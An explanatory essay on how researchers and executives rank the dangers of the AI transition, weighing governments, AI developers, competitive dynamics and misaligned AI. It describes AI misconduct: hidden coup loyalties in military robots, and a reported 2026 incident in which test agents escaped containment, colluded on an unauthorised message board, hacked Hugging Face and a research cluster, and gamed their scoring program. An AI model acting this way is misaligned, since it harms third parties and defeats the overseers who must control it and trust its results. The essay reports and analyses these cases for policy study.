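# Governments, AI developers, markets or AI itself: how people rank the dangers of the AI transition

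## What is being ranked, and what makes a force worth worrying about

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence comes to do much of the work that people do now, and perhaps to make many of their decisions. Researchers, officials and executives who expect it to be dangerous disagree about where the danger comes from. Some fear the companies that build the most capable systems, and some fear the governments that may seize those systems or use them against their own citizens. Others fear the competition that pushes both to hurry, or the AI itself. This disagreement matters in practice because someone who fears companies most will often want more government control over AI, while someone who fears governments most will often want less.

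Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Some definitions are stricter than others. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) plan for a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

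### The candidates

AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They control the models and employ many of the people who understand them best, but they have no army and no power to make laws.

Critics of autocracies fear that AI would make repression permanent. In democracies, people fear that officials would use AI to escape the checks that courts, elections and reluctant soldiers now impose. A government may also set up a centralised project, a single AGI effort that it leads or closely oversees, in place of several competing companies.

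Small groups, such as terrorists or criminal gangs, could use AI to build weapons or attack computer networks. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) separates this danger from the use of AI to seize or hold power, which he expects from larger and more established actors.

Markets and rivalry between states create competitive dynamics, which are pressures on companies or states to move faster and less carefully than each would choose if the others held back. These pressures are one source of structural risk, meaning harm that comes from the incentives and arrangements around a technology rather than from one actor's mistake or malice. Gradual disempowerment is a slow form of structural risk in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in work, government and culture, without anyone seizing power.

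The AI systems themselves are a candidate because of misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the research, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. A system may also learn the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

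In an AI takeover, misaligned systems gain lasting control over humanity. In a human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to gain lasting, unaccountable control over a country or the world, and the AI may work exactly as its controller wishes. Power concentration is a broader term for a few people or groups holding a growing share of economic, military or political power, and human takeover is its extreme form. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours points out in *Extreme power concentration* that some of the same dynamics would help either kind of takeover. A coup today needs many people to join in or stand aside. A large enough workforce of AI systems could remove that need, whether a misaligned AI or a general directs it.

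Two people can agree on every step of an imagined coup and still classify it under different dangers, depending on which of these definitions they use. Shah and colleagues count harm as misalignment when the AI knowingly acts against the developer's intent, and as misuse when a user instructs it to do harm against the developer's intent. If a developer's leaders used their own obedient AI against the country, the harm would fit neither description, though the paper says its categories are not exhaustive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a looser definition, under which a system can also be misaligned with the intentions of society as a whole, so the leaders' AI would count as misaligned.

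### Actors and processes

A list that includes governments, companies, terrorist groups and competition compares unlike things, because competition has no intentions, while the others contain people who do. Voters can remove a government, and a court can fine a company or jail its managers, but nobody can do any of this to a market.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, brought this difference into the policy debate. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically and often maliciously. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories draw attention to the last step in a long causal chain. They proposed adding a category for structure, which they identify by imagining one agent behaving differently. If the danger largely goes away once a malicious user loses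 access or a careless engineer takes more care, misuse or accident describes it well enough. If the risk stays about the same, the cause lies in the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

Their historical example is the railway before the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced European states into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped cause a war that few had sought. Historians still dispute this reading, but in it the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. AI could create a similar danger with nuclear weapons. If it helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, even a defensively minded government might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war might involve no AI at all.

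Shah and colleagues, whose co-authors include Dafoe, still use this scheme's categories of misuse and structure, but in effect they split accidents into misalignment and mistakes, in which the system does not know that its outputs will do harm. They call structural risks a much bigger category but leave them out of their plan, because an AI developer can do little about dangers that call for new norms and institutions. That is reasonable for one company's research paper, but it means that the amount of technical work on a danger is a poor guide to its size.

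AI systems are hard to classify as either actors or processes. Shah and colleagues treat a misaligned system as an adversary, though they admit to using a very broad sense of what it means for a system to "know" something. Competition is more clearly a process, since it harms people only when companies or states act under its pressure. Ranking competition above AI developers therefore implies that developers would mostly behave well if their rivals let them. Someone who ranks developers higher expects them to behave badly even without a race, so the two views disagree about what developers would do with a secure lead.

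### Five questions in one

"Whom should we fear most?" can mean at least five things: who could do the most harm, who is most likely to do harm, whose harm would be hardest to undo, who is most responsible for preventing harm, and where extra effort would help most.

How much harm someone could do depends on what the scale counts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see one another's answers and may revise their own. The top level of their severity scale covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harms such as global democratic collapse and authoritarian lock-in. They concede that these may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths. Someone who accepts that correction will rank would-be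 dictators as more dangerous, even with no new evidence about them.

Estimates of likelihood need a time limit. Saeri and colleagues asked about the five years to late 2030, and someone thinking about the whole century can rank the dangers differently without contradicting their results. Many rankings also combine likelihood with capacity. Amodei does this when he weighs access to AI and political power together with a record of repression.

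Some harms destroy the means of repairing them. A court can break up a monopoly, but not if the monopolist has captured the court. 80,000 Hours considers extreme power concentration especially dangerous because it would probably reinforce itself, since those in power could use their advantage in AI to secure their position. Misaligned AI raises a similar worry. According to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, regaining control of an AI system could be expensive or even impossible.

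The actor responsible for preventing a harm may not be the one likely to cause it. A drug regulator, for example, has a duty to stop harmful medicines that it would never make. Saeri and colleagues divide responsibility into obligation (who should lead), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (whose conduct contributes to the harm). They asked about seven kinds of actor, all human institutions or roles, and included competitive dynamics among the 24 risks instead. Respondents could therefore rate a race as a severe risk, but could assign the duty to restrain it only to those actors.

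The question about extra effort depends partly on neglectedness, which is how little money and work a problem already receives for its size. 80,000 Hours considers scale, neglectedness and solvability together. It places extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems and knows of only a few dozen people who work on the AI-driven form of it. But it advises most readers to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly for now, partly because badly executed plans could backfire.

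### An invented example

These figures are made up. Suppose that, over some fixed period, a government has a 4% chance of doing harm of size 90 on an arbitrary scale, a company has a 2% chance of doing the same amount of harm, and market pressure has a 20% chance of leading to harm of size 20. Expected harm is the chance multiplied by the size. Suppose also that one more unit of effort, say a year's work by a small team, reduces each expected harm by a different percentage.

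| Force (invented) | Chance | Size | Expected harm | Share removed by one more unit of effort | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 4% | 90 | 3.6 | 1% | 0.036 |
| Company | 2% | 90 | 1.8 | 5% | 0.09 |
| Market pressure | 20% | 20 | 4.0 | 0.5% | 0.02 |

People who agree on every fact in this example can still rank the three forces differently. Market pressure comes first if they rank by expected harm, followed by the government and then the company. The order reverses if they rank by what another unit of effort would achieve. If they rank by the size of the harm alone, the government and the company tie, with market pressure well behind.

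According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000, a standard for risk management, advises ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. With the invented figures, that rule puts about 43% of the effort into market pressure and 19% into the company, although an extra unit spent on the company removes four and a half times as much harm. The rule is a sensible default when nobody knows what effort will achieve, which is often the case with AI. Otherwise, the best allocation depends on the fifth column, the harm removed by each extra unit, and those figures are usually the hardest to estimate. They also tend to shrink as spending grows, so the best use of the next unit may change.

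The table also doesn't show how long each harm lasts. Two harms should not both be given a size of 90 if one lasts ten years and the other lasts forever, unless whoever chose the numbers already took duration into account.

### Why shares of blame need not add up to 100%

Dangers listed in separate rows can combine to cause a single harm. Suppose an AI developer that is behind in a race cuts short its security testing, and a government exploits the resulting flaw to take the model and use it against its opponents. Without the race, the developer would have finished the tests. Without the flaw, the government could not have taken the model. If the government had been less ambitious, the flaw would have been only an embarrassment. Removing any one of the three would have prevented all of the harm, so each is responsible for 100% of it, and their shares add up to 300%.

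Epidemiologists face the same problem. The population attributable fraction is the share of disease that would disappear if a given exposure were removed. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions for several exposures can add up to more than 100%. Statisticians can bring the total back to 100% by giving weights to combinations of causes. In the example of the stolen model, that would assign all the harm to "race plus error plus ambition", which is correct but doesn't show which of the three to fear most.

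Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The engineers, the executive and the market all help explain the crash, and the role of one does not reduce the role of another. Saeri and colleagues allow for this by having experts rate each actor separately from 1 to 5, so a high rating for AI developers does not lower the rating for governments, which was also high.

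### "Caution" and "competition"

In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky (2021) described how different fears lead to opposite actions. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, was writing about AI that could automate scientific and technological progress. In his "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from building such AI too fast or too recklessly. His "competition" frame is about who builds it first. By "competition" he means a strategy of helping the right side win, not the competitive dynamics that make everyone hurry.

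People in the caution frame want to discourage heavy investment in AI and build trust between the great powers. People in the competition frame often want to speed up a country or company they trust, and they tend to favour a more adversarial foreign policy. Each side can see the other's work as harmful. Karnofsky admits that the frames can overlap, since a cautious person might want one country to hurry now so that it can use its lead to work on safety later.

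Karnofsky took both frames seriously and was unsure which mattered more, but he feared that people would overrate competition, because helping good people beat bad people is more exciting than avoiding an outcome that is bad for everyone, and because speeding up AI development pays well. He also expected people to be overconfident about who the good people are. He ranked misaligned AI as the worst outcome. The next worst was a world in which rival powers with very advanced technology struggle for influence, which could end with a single regime in permanent control.

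How people rank the dangers depends a good deal on how hard they think it is to prevent misalignment. Those who think it very hard lean towards caution, while those who think it easy expect that whoever develops advanced AI first will be able to use it effectively, so they care most about who gets there first. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5% and others above 95%.

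Reducing misalignment may make misuse more dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, although in principle some approaches could avoid this. An AI that reliably does what its controller wants will also do what a would-be dictator wants if he controls it. In the invented table, suppose that the company's expected harm comes from misaligned AI, and that the unit of effort which removes 0.09 of it works by making the AI more obedient. If the government can get the same AI, and that obedience raises the government's own expected harm of 3.6 by more than 0.09, or 2.5%, the effort increases total expected harm.

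## The case for fearing governments most

Unlike companies, governments already have police, soldiers, prisons and the power to make laws. The main reason to fear governments most is that AI could make these powers much harder to resist. A separate fear is that regulating AI might require a state with far too much power.

### Amodei's ranking

Amodei's essay of January 2026 is about "powerful AI", his term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and can run as millions of copies at once. He thought it might be only one or two years away. He is probably much more worried about people using it to gain power than about terrorists using it. A terrorist needs only one attack to succeed, but someone seeking power has to overcome everyone else, which favours actors who are already strong or closest to AI.

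He decides which of these actors to fear by asking who has the most access to AI, who starts with the most political power and who has a history of repression.

The Chinese Communist Party comes first because it combines all three. China is second only to the United States in AI capabilities and is the country most likely to overtake it. Its government is autocratic, runs a high-tech surveillance state and has already used AI against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. Amodei thinks that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China, and that the Chinese people would be its most likely victims.

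He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second. He wants to arm them with AI because he sees no other way to resist autocracies, but he compares them to an immune system, which can attack the body it protects. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits searches and the Posse Comitatus Act limits the use of the army for policing. Because AI tools need so few operators, officials might use them to get around such safeguards, some of which are already eroding in some democracies.

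Non-democratic countries with large data centres rank third. Most of them have no company that trains leading models, so they cannot advance the technology. They could still seize data centres on their soil, including foreign-built ones, and use the AI running there.

AI developers rank fourth. They control data centres, understand the models best, and in some cases interact daily with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to manipulate. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

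The US government would score at least as high as the Chinese Communist Party on access to AI, and it also has ample political power. The Party therefore ranks first and the US government second because of China's autocratic system and its record. Someone who expects American safeguards to erode quickly could accept all three criteria and still rank the US government first.

Amodei's ranking also covers only people who might misuse AI to gain power. He discusses misaligned AI separately and does not place it above or below any government, so a reader could accept the whole ranking and still fear misaligned AI more.

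### How AI would weaken the checks on repression

A dictator needs other people to listen to phone calls, read files, make arrests, guard prisons and shoot at crowds that will not go home. Any of them can refuse, warn the victim, leak the order or join the crowd. Amodei argues that this limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because many people will not do certain things to others. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, makes the same claim about the history of authoritarian rule.

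Amodei describes four tools that would reduce the need for these people. The first is surveillance. Powerful AI could probably break into almost any computer system and make sense of all the messages it found there. It could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so outright, and find disloyal groups as they formed. A state would no longer need large numbers of informers and censors, who might protect a friend or miss something.

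Personalised propaganda would reduce the number of people who want to resist. Amodei imagines an AI agent that gets to know someone over years and gradually shapes all of their opinions. His evidence for this is thinner. He points to the attachments some people already form to chatbots, and to cases of what the press calls AI psychosis.

Autonomous weapons would replace the soldiers and riot police, who might refuse to fire on a crowd out of conscience or because they have relatives in it. Millions of armed drones could defeat an army or follow every citizen around. He notes that the drones used in Ukraine are mostly not fully autonomous.

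The last tool is strategic advice. Today a ruler depends on generals, diplomats and officials who know things he does not and can therefore bargain with him. An AI strategist could replace much of that knowledge and work out how best to combine the other three tools.

Together, these tools would make refusal and defection much less effective. Soldiers cannot disobey an order that goes straight to a drone, and the surveillance system keeps running without an official who changes sides. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

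The same thing could happen in a democracy without anyone obviously breaking the law. Amodei writes that the US government could probably record conversations in public places on a huge scale without violating the Constitution. In the past, officials could not have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and build a picture of most citizens' loyalties.

There is good reason to expect that repression will need fewer willing people with AI, but nobody knows whether the number would fall so low that refusing would no longer matter. Somebody must still maintain the drones, run the data centres and guard the ruler, and a plot among fifty people can leak. The AI would also have to obey reliably, which people who fear misalignment doubt.

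### Nuclear weapons and better defences

Amodei argues that nuclear weapons might not deter a country with powerful AI from conquest, though some people expect them to. He says such AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. He also doubts that a government would start a nuclear war over a swarm of drones. And if a country could take over others with surveillance and propaganda alone, there might never be a clear moment to threaten nuclear war.

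The attacks on submarines and satellites are conjecture, and Amodei concedes that deterrence may hold but argues that the stakes are too high to rely on it. That is a sound reason to protect the weapons better, as he recommends, but it does not show that conquest is likely. The point about there being no clear moment is stronger because it needs no technical breakthrough. The domestic half of his argument would still hold even if the objection were entirely right, because deterrence between states does not protect people whose own government turns AI on them.

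His reply also creates a problem for his own plan for a coalition of democracies to become predominant in powerful AI. If AI can threaten nuclear forces, China and Russia would have reason to fear that coalition and would face the pressure to strike first that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe.

Another objection is that defences will improve along with the weapons, through drones that shoot down other drones, better computer security and perhaps ways of making people resistant to propaganda. Amodei answers that only comparably powerful AI could provide such defences. Each generation of AI can also help build the next, so the leader's advantage might grow until nobody could catch up. He adds that even if several powers stayed level, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own.

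The claim that defenders need comparable AI seems too strong. Amodei writes that there is some hope that defence can keep up with attack in computer security, although he thinks this would not help against the country with the most powerful AI. His answer therefore depends on the size of that country's lead and how much advantage it gives. Anthropic estimates that leading US models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It is far from obvious that either lead would be decisive.

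He is right about domestic repression, since a balance of power between states would not help a dissident in Xinjiang. But his own remedy is limited in the same way, because a democratic lead would not by itself free anyone in China or better protect Americans from their own government.

### What studies of AI and repression have found

If AI helps a state control its people, police forces with more AI should face less unrest and perhaps need fewer officers. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) looked for both effects in China. Its data are now old, running from 2013 to 2020, and the AI it studied was facial recognition, which is far simpler than anything Amodei has in mind.

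The study combined 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats, drawn from a database that extracts events from news reports, with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. These included 28,023 public security contracts with facial-recognition companies. Local police bought more AI in the three months after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

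It is harder to establish whether the AI then reduced unrest. Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of unrest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues identified local weather conditions, such as thunder and rain, that made unrest more or less likely on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Then they tested whether equally favourable weather for unrest led to less of it where the police already had more AI.

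One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter, or by about half when police had also bought cameras. Neither cameras without AI nor AI bought by other public bodies had this effect. A year after buying AI, police forces also hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits went into desk jobs. This is the nearest thing to direct evidence for Amodei's mechanism, though these forces are still far from being able to do without patrol officers.

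The places with more AI were not chosen at random, so some other difference between them could explain part of the result. The main estimate is also imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the analysis it meets only the loosest conventional standard of statistical significance. Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI contributes to the state's coercive power, not that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

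They also found that repression helped the AI industry. Two years after their first police contract in an area with recent unrest, companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Some of these were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to control its people may therefore gain a stronger AI industry and better tools.

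A more recent study, *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), covers more countries but measures less. It compares six systems using audits, official documents and investigative reports.

| System | Where | Purpose | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading number plates | Police must record why they search the data, but often give vague reasons |
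| Facial-recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Officers have wide discretion over when to use them |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | In tests it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Gaza | Recommending military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang | Monitoring residents | Simple rules, applied to vast amounts of personal data, decide whom to detain |
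| Sfera | Moscow | Metro payments by face | By 2022, police had detained 141 people it identified, over their part in protests |

Sania and colleagues found features that enable repression, including merged databases, gaps in the law and weak oversight, in both democracies and autocracies. They had expected the two to differ a lot. A human check can fail even while people are still in a position to refuse, as may have happened with Lavender, the Israeli military's targeting system. The military says that its analysts verify each target, but according to investigative reports, they only checked that the target was male because they had performance standards to meet.

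The study does not show that democracies are as dangerous as autocracies. Sania and colleagues chose systems used for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, looked for features that enable repression, and left the features that restrain it for later work. They also did not measure how much repression each system caused. Amsterdam audited SlimmeCheck and then scrapped it, an example of such a restraint working. However, the American and British systems are still expanding, as are the Chinese and Russian ones.

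None of the six systems needed especially capable AI. If simple rules are enough for mass detention, denying China the best chips will not stop today's repression. At most it would delay the more complete repression that Amodei fears.

### The fear of a global regulator

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, fears what governments might do in the name of making AI safe. In an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024, he disagreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has argued that the world needs effective global governance to deal with dangerous technologies. Thiel said that to stop people building dangerous AI, the authorities would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He argued that any authority powerful enough to do that could control the whole world, with no rival state left to check it. He compared it to East Germany,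 but with no other country to escape to.

Thiel uses the biblical figure of the Antichrist for a ruler or system that gains this kind of power by promising "peace and safety". He thinks few people would choose a world surveillance state for its own sake, but that people frightened enough of nuclear war, pandemics or AI might accept one. He agrees that the technologies are dangerous but thinks stopping them is more dangerous, because without growth people fight over a fixed amount of wealth and politics becomes more autocratic. He says he would worry more about world government than about catastrophe because nobody else is worried about world government. That may be a reason to give the risk more attention, but it doesn't show that world government is the more likely disaster.

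Thiel has since taken the idea further. In a September 2025 lecture, which Space Daily reported from recordings, he treated financial regulation as a sign that a world government had begun to emerge. In July 2026 he published a second essay on the Antichrist with Sam Wolfe in the religious magazine *First Things*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. He complains that if regulators are unwitting servants of the Antichrist, nobody can discuss whether a particular rule is any good, though he does not accuse Thiel of insincerity.

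Without the theology, Thiel's argument depends on the claim that controlling AI means watching everyone, which isn't necessary for now. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, so a regulator could inspect chip makers and large data centres without monitoring everyone else. Thiel's claim would be stronger if dangerous models became cheap to copy. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers already get close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. It also points out that users can strip the safeguards from a model once its developer lets anyone download it. A government determined to stop every dangerous copy might well want the powers that Thiel describes.

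Amodei has a milder version of the same fear. He warns that an overreaction to AI-assisted bioterrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. But he wants new laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, to stop the US government using AI for mass surveillance at home. Thiel's argument applies mainly to treaties and international bodies, and has little force against laws like these, which would take power away from the state.

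### A ranking by an interested party

Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies he ranks fourth. Ranking the Chinese Communist Party first supports the ban he wants on selling it chips. That ban would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His view that democracies must arm themselves against autocracies also supports Anthropic's work for US defence and intelligence agencies.

Anthropic's paper of May 2026 describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls, its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, and cheap Chinese AI has spread around the world. To bring about the first, Anthropic asks the US government to close loopholes in its export controls, act against distillation and promote American AI abroad. All three measures would probably also help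 Anthropic's business. Neither scenario includes a democratic government using AI against its own people, although Amodei had ranked that danger second four months earlier.

In his defence, Amodei calls it "somewhat awkward" to rank AI companies when he is their competitor and colleague, and he asks for a lot of scrutiny of how they are run. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda. He also wants firm limits on what the US government may do with AI. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that the company and the government sometimes want different things.

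Having a motive does not make Amodei's argument wrong, but it is a reason to give less weight to claims that readers must take on his word. These include his forecast that powerful AI will probably arrive within the few years that China is still short of advanced chips, and his worry that the leader's advantage could keep growing. Both claims make export controls look urgent, and outsiders cannot easily check either.

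Much of the case does not depend on him. 80,000 Hours also argues that AI could make a coup possible without many people taking part. Beraja and colleagues, who acknowledge funding from the US National Science Foundation, Harvard and the British Academy, found that police use of AI reduced unrest. Governments also command armies and can change the law to permit what they want to do, which anyone can see without inside knowledge of AI.

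Amodei's exact order is much less well supported. He puts China first because he judges it the government most likely to build a global dictatorship, but someone in Ohio who wants to know who might spy on her or arrest her has more reason to worry about the US government. His low ranking of AI developers is even harder to defend. He puts them fourth largely because they lack the infrastructure of a state, but much of that infrastructure is police, soldiers, analysts and clerks. If AI can replace those people for a government, it might replace them for a company too. The more of them it can replace, the less reason there is to rank AI developers so far below governments.

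## The case for fearing AI developers most

Critics fear AI developers for three reasons, which they often conflate. A developer's leaders could use their AI to seize power. A developer could cause a disaster through carelessness. Developers could also use lobbying and campaign money to shape regulation in their favor.

Someone can believe any one of these and reject the others. A company can be careless without wanting to seize power, and a company may lobby hard for rules that would make it safer. The remedies also differ, since safety inspectors would do little about a chief executive who plans a coup, and limits on political donations would not stop an accident. But if companies succeed in weakening the rules, both a coup and an accident could become more likely, because fewer outsiders would be watching.

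### Whom a private AGI would obey

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes one argument about the seizure of power in its note *AGI and World Government* (2026). It calls the note work in progress and does not plan to take it further.

Even if alignment works and an AGI does what its makers specify, someone must decide what to specify. A developer can write a constitution for its AI, but no document covers every case, and someone has to interpret and change it. Forethought thinks the most obvious arrangement is for the AGI project's governing board to have the final say. The project would then control its AGI and every later system it built.

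A company's AGI would by default answer either to the chief executive or to the board and shareholders. If it answers to the chief executive and is powerful enough to dominate the world, the chief executive would probably be a dictator. If it answers to the board, the chief executive might still outwit the directors and largest shareholders, make a deal with them or ignore them. Even if none of this happened, the largest shareholders would have power over everyone else. Nobody has designed or tested corporate governance to control political power.

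All this matters only if the company gets far ahead. Forethought describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that the first AGI quickly leads to superintelligence. The company might then automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. Forethought admits that this is speculative, and also lists a less dramatic possibility, in which progress hits bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up.

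The one small test of how well a board can control a chief executive came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The employees had more influence on the outcome than the board did. If AI had been doing most of the company's work, the outcome might have depended on whose orders the AI followed.

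A developer could avoid this default by training its AI to refuse illegal orders from everyone, including the chief executive, and letting outsiders check that it had done so. Forethought also considers a private company less likely to become a world government than either a national or an international project, because the company's own government could step in first. Its argument is therefore a stronger reason to think that a company should not have this much power than to think that a company would get it. It supports putting companies near the top of a ranking based on how bad each danger would be, but gives much less support for doing so in a ranking based on likelihood.

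### How AI could make a coup easier

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, also at Forethought, ask how one person or a very small group could take over a country, even an established democracy. They identify three ways advanced AI would increase the risk of a coup.

One danger is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader. Amodei sees much the same danger in governments, where AI would replace the people who might refuse an order. It applies to heads of government at least as much as to company executives, because a president who replaced soldiers and civil servants with obedient AI would control an army and a bureaucracy rather than just a company. But an executive who replaced his engineers would have removed the people most likely to notice a plot and warn someone.

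Hidden loyalties set developers apart more clearly. A developer's leader could train AI that serves its users normally while secretly working for him. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass their security tests, then carry out a coup after the army deploys them. The plotter could use robots the government had bought from his company instead of building his own army. If AI systems also did most of the work of designing their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to them.

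A head of government would find it harder than an AI developer to build a hidden loyalty into an AI system alone, since he would need people with access to the training. He could, though, put pressure on a developer or use a centralised project where those people already worked for him. The attempt would be risky for anyone, because the loyalty would have to survive later training and stay hidden until the right moment, and one premature act could expose the whole plot. But inspectors have no test that could reliably rule out a hidden loyalty in a system clever enough to recognise a test.

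The remaining factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. People who kept superhuman AI to themselves could use it to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public and break into computers until they had enough power to stage a coup. Company leaders have an obvious opportunity because they can use a model before outsiders know it exists. OpenAI already has models that only its staff can use, including the one most responsible for the security incident described below. But OpenAI describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is not an internal model, so the advantage it gave was probably far smaller than a coup would require. A head of government could get exclusive access by taking control of a developer, and would also have the police and army.

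Loyal workforces and exclusive access therefore give no strong reason to rank companies as more dangerous than governments. Hidden loyalties do give a reason, but mainly where governments buy their most important AI from one supplier and cannot inspect it properly. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying from several independent suppliers. They also want developers to check their systems for hidden loyalties, enforce rules against misuse, and share their best systems with several parties. Sharing the systems would make exclusive access harder, but each extra party could leak or misuse them.

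### The accidents of 2026

The evidence for carelessness is much better. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could break into software. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and OpenAI meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another. They got around these limits and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

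Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. The agents already had answers that would have passed, but they believed the program would check how they had found them. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never included such a check.

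Several people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble:

- In late May a team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call decided that the test could continue.
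- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Engineers rebuilt it and the tests resumed, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.
- On 16 July Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July.

OpenAI may also have trained the agents to behave this way. Axios reports that in some training runs, models received rewards after using forbidden methods. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the original, copied it and got a high score.

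OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Hindsight is a weaker defence here than it would be for a team that sees one agent among tens of thousands doing something odd. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to break into things, with reduced safeguards, so its staff should have been looking for evidence that they could get out. Calling this negligence seems reasonable, at least in the everyday sense of failing to act on a warning.

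Other developers had problems like OpenAI's. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta each said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. Similar mistakes at several companies may have a common cause, and competition is an obvious candidate.

OpenAI responded by locking away the internal model, delaying training runs of its most advanced systems and tightening its security. In late August it was still pausing some work and had delayed the release of its next model, Astra. It called the incident a "warning shot" and said it would slow the growth of its models' abilities when its safeguards needed time to catch up. These pauses are evidence that a developer can stop when it wants. But OpenAI delayed the training only after its agents had attacked another company, and outsiders would find it hard to enforce a promise to slow down.

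None of this is evidence of ambition, and nobody has produced any sign that OpenAI's leaders wanted the attack, which also let the agents read 956 of the company's own stored secrets. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical review concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The incident also gives some reason to doubt that a corporate coup is close, because a chief executive could hardly rely on agents that break into his own company to cheat on a test. However, if OpenAI could miss what hundreds of agents were doing, it might also miss an employee secretly misusing them.

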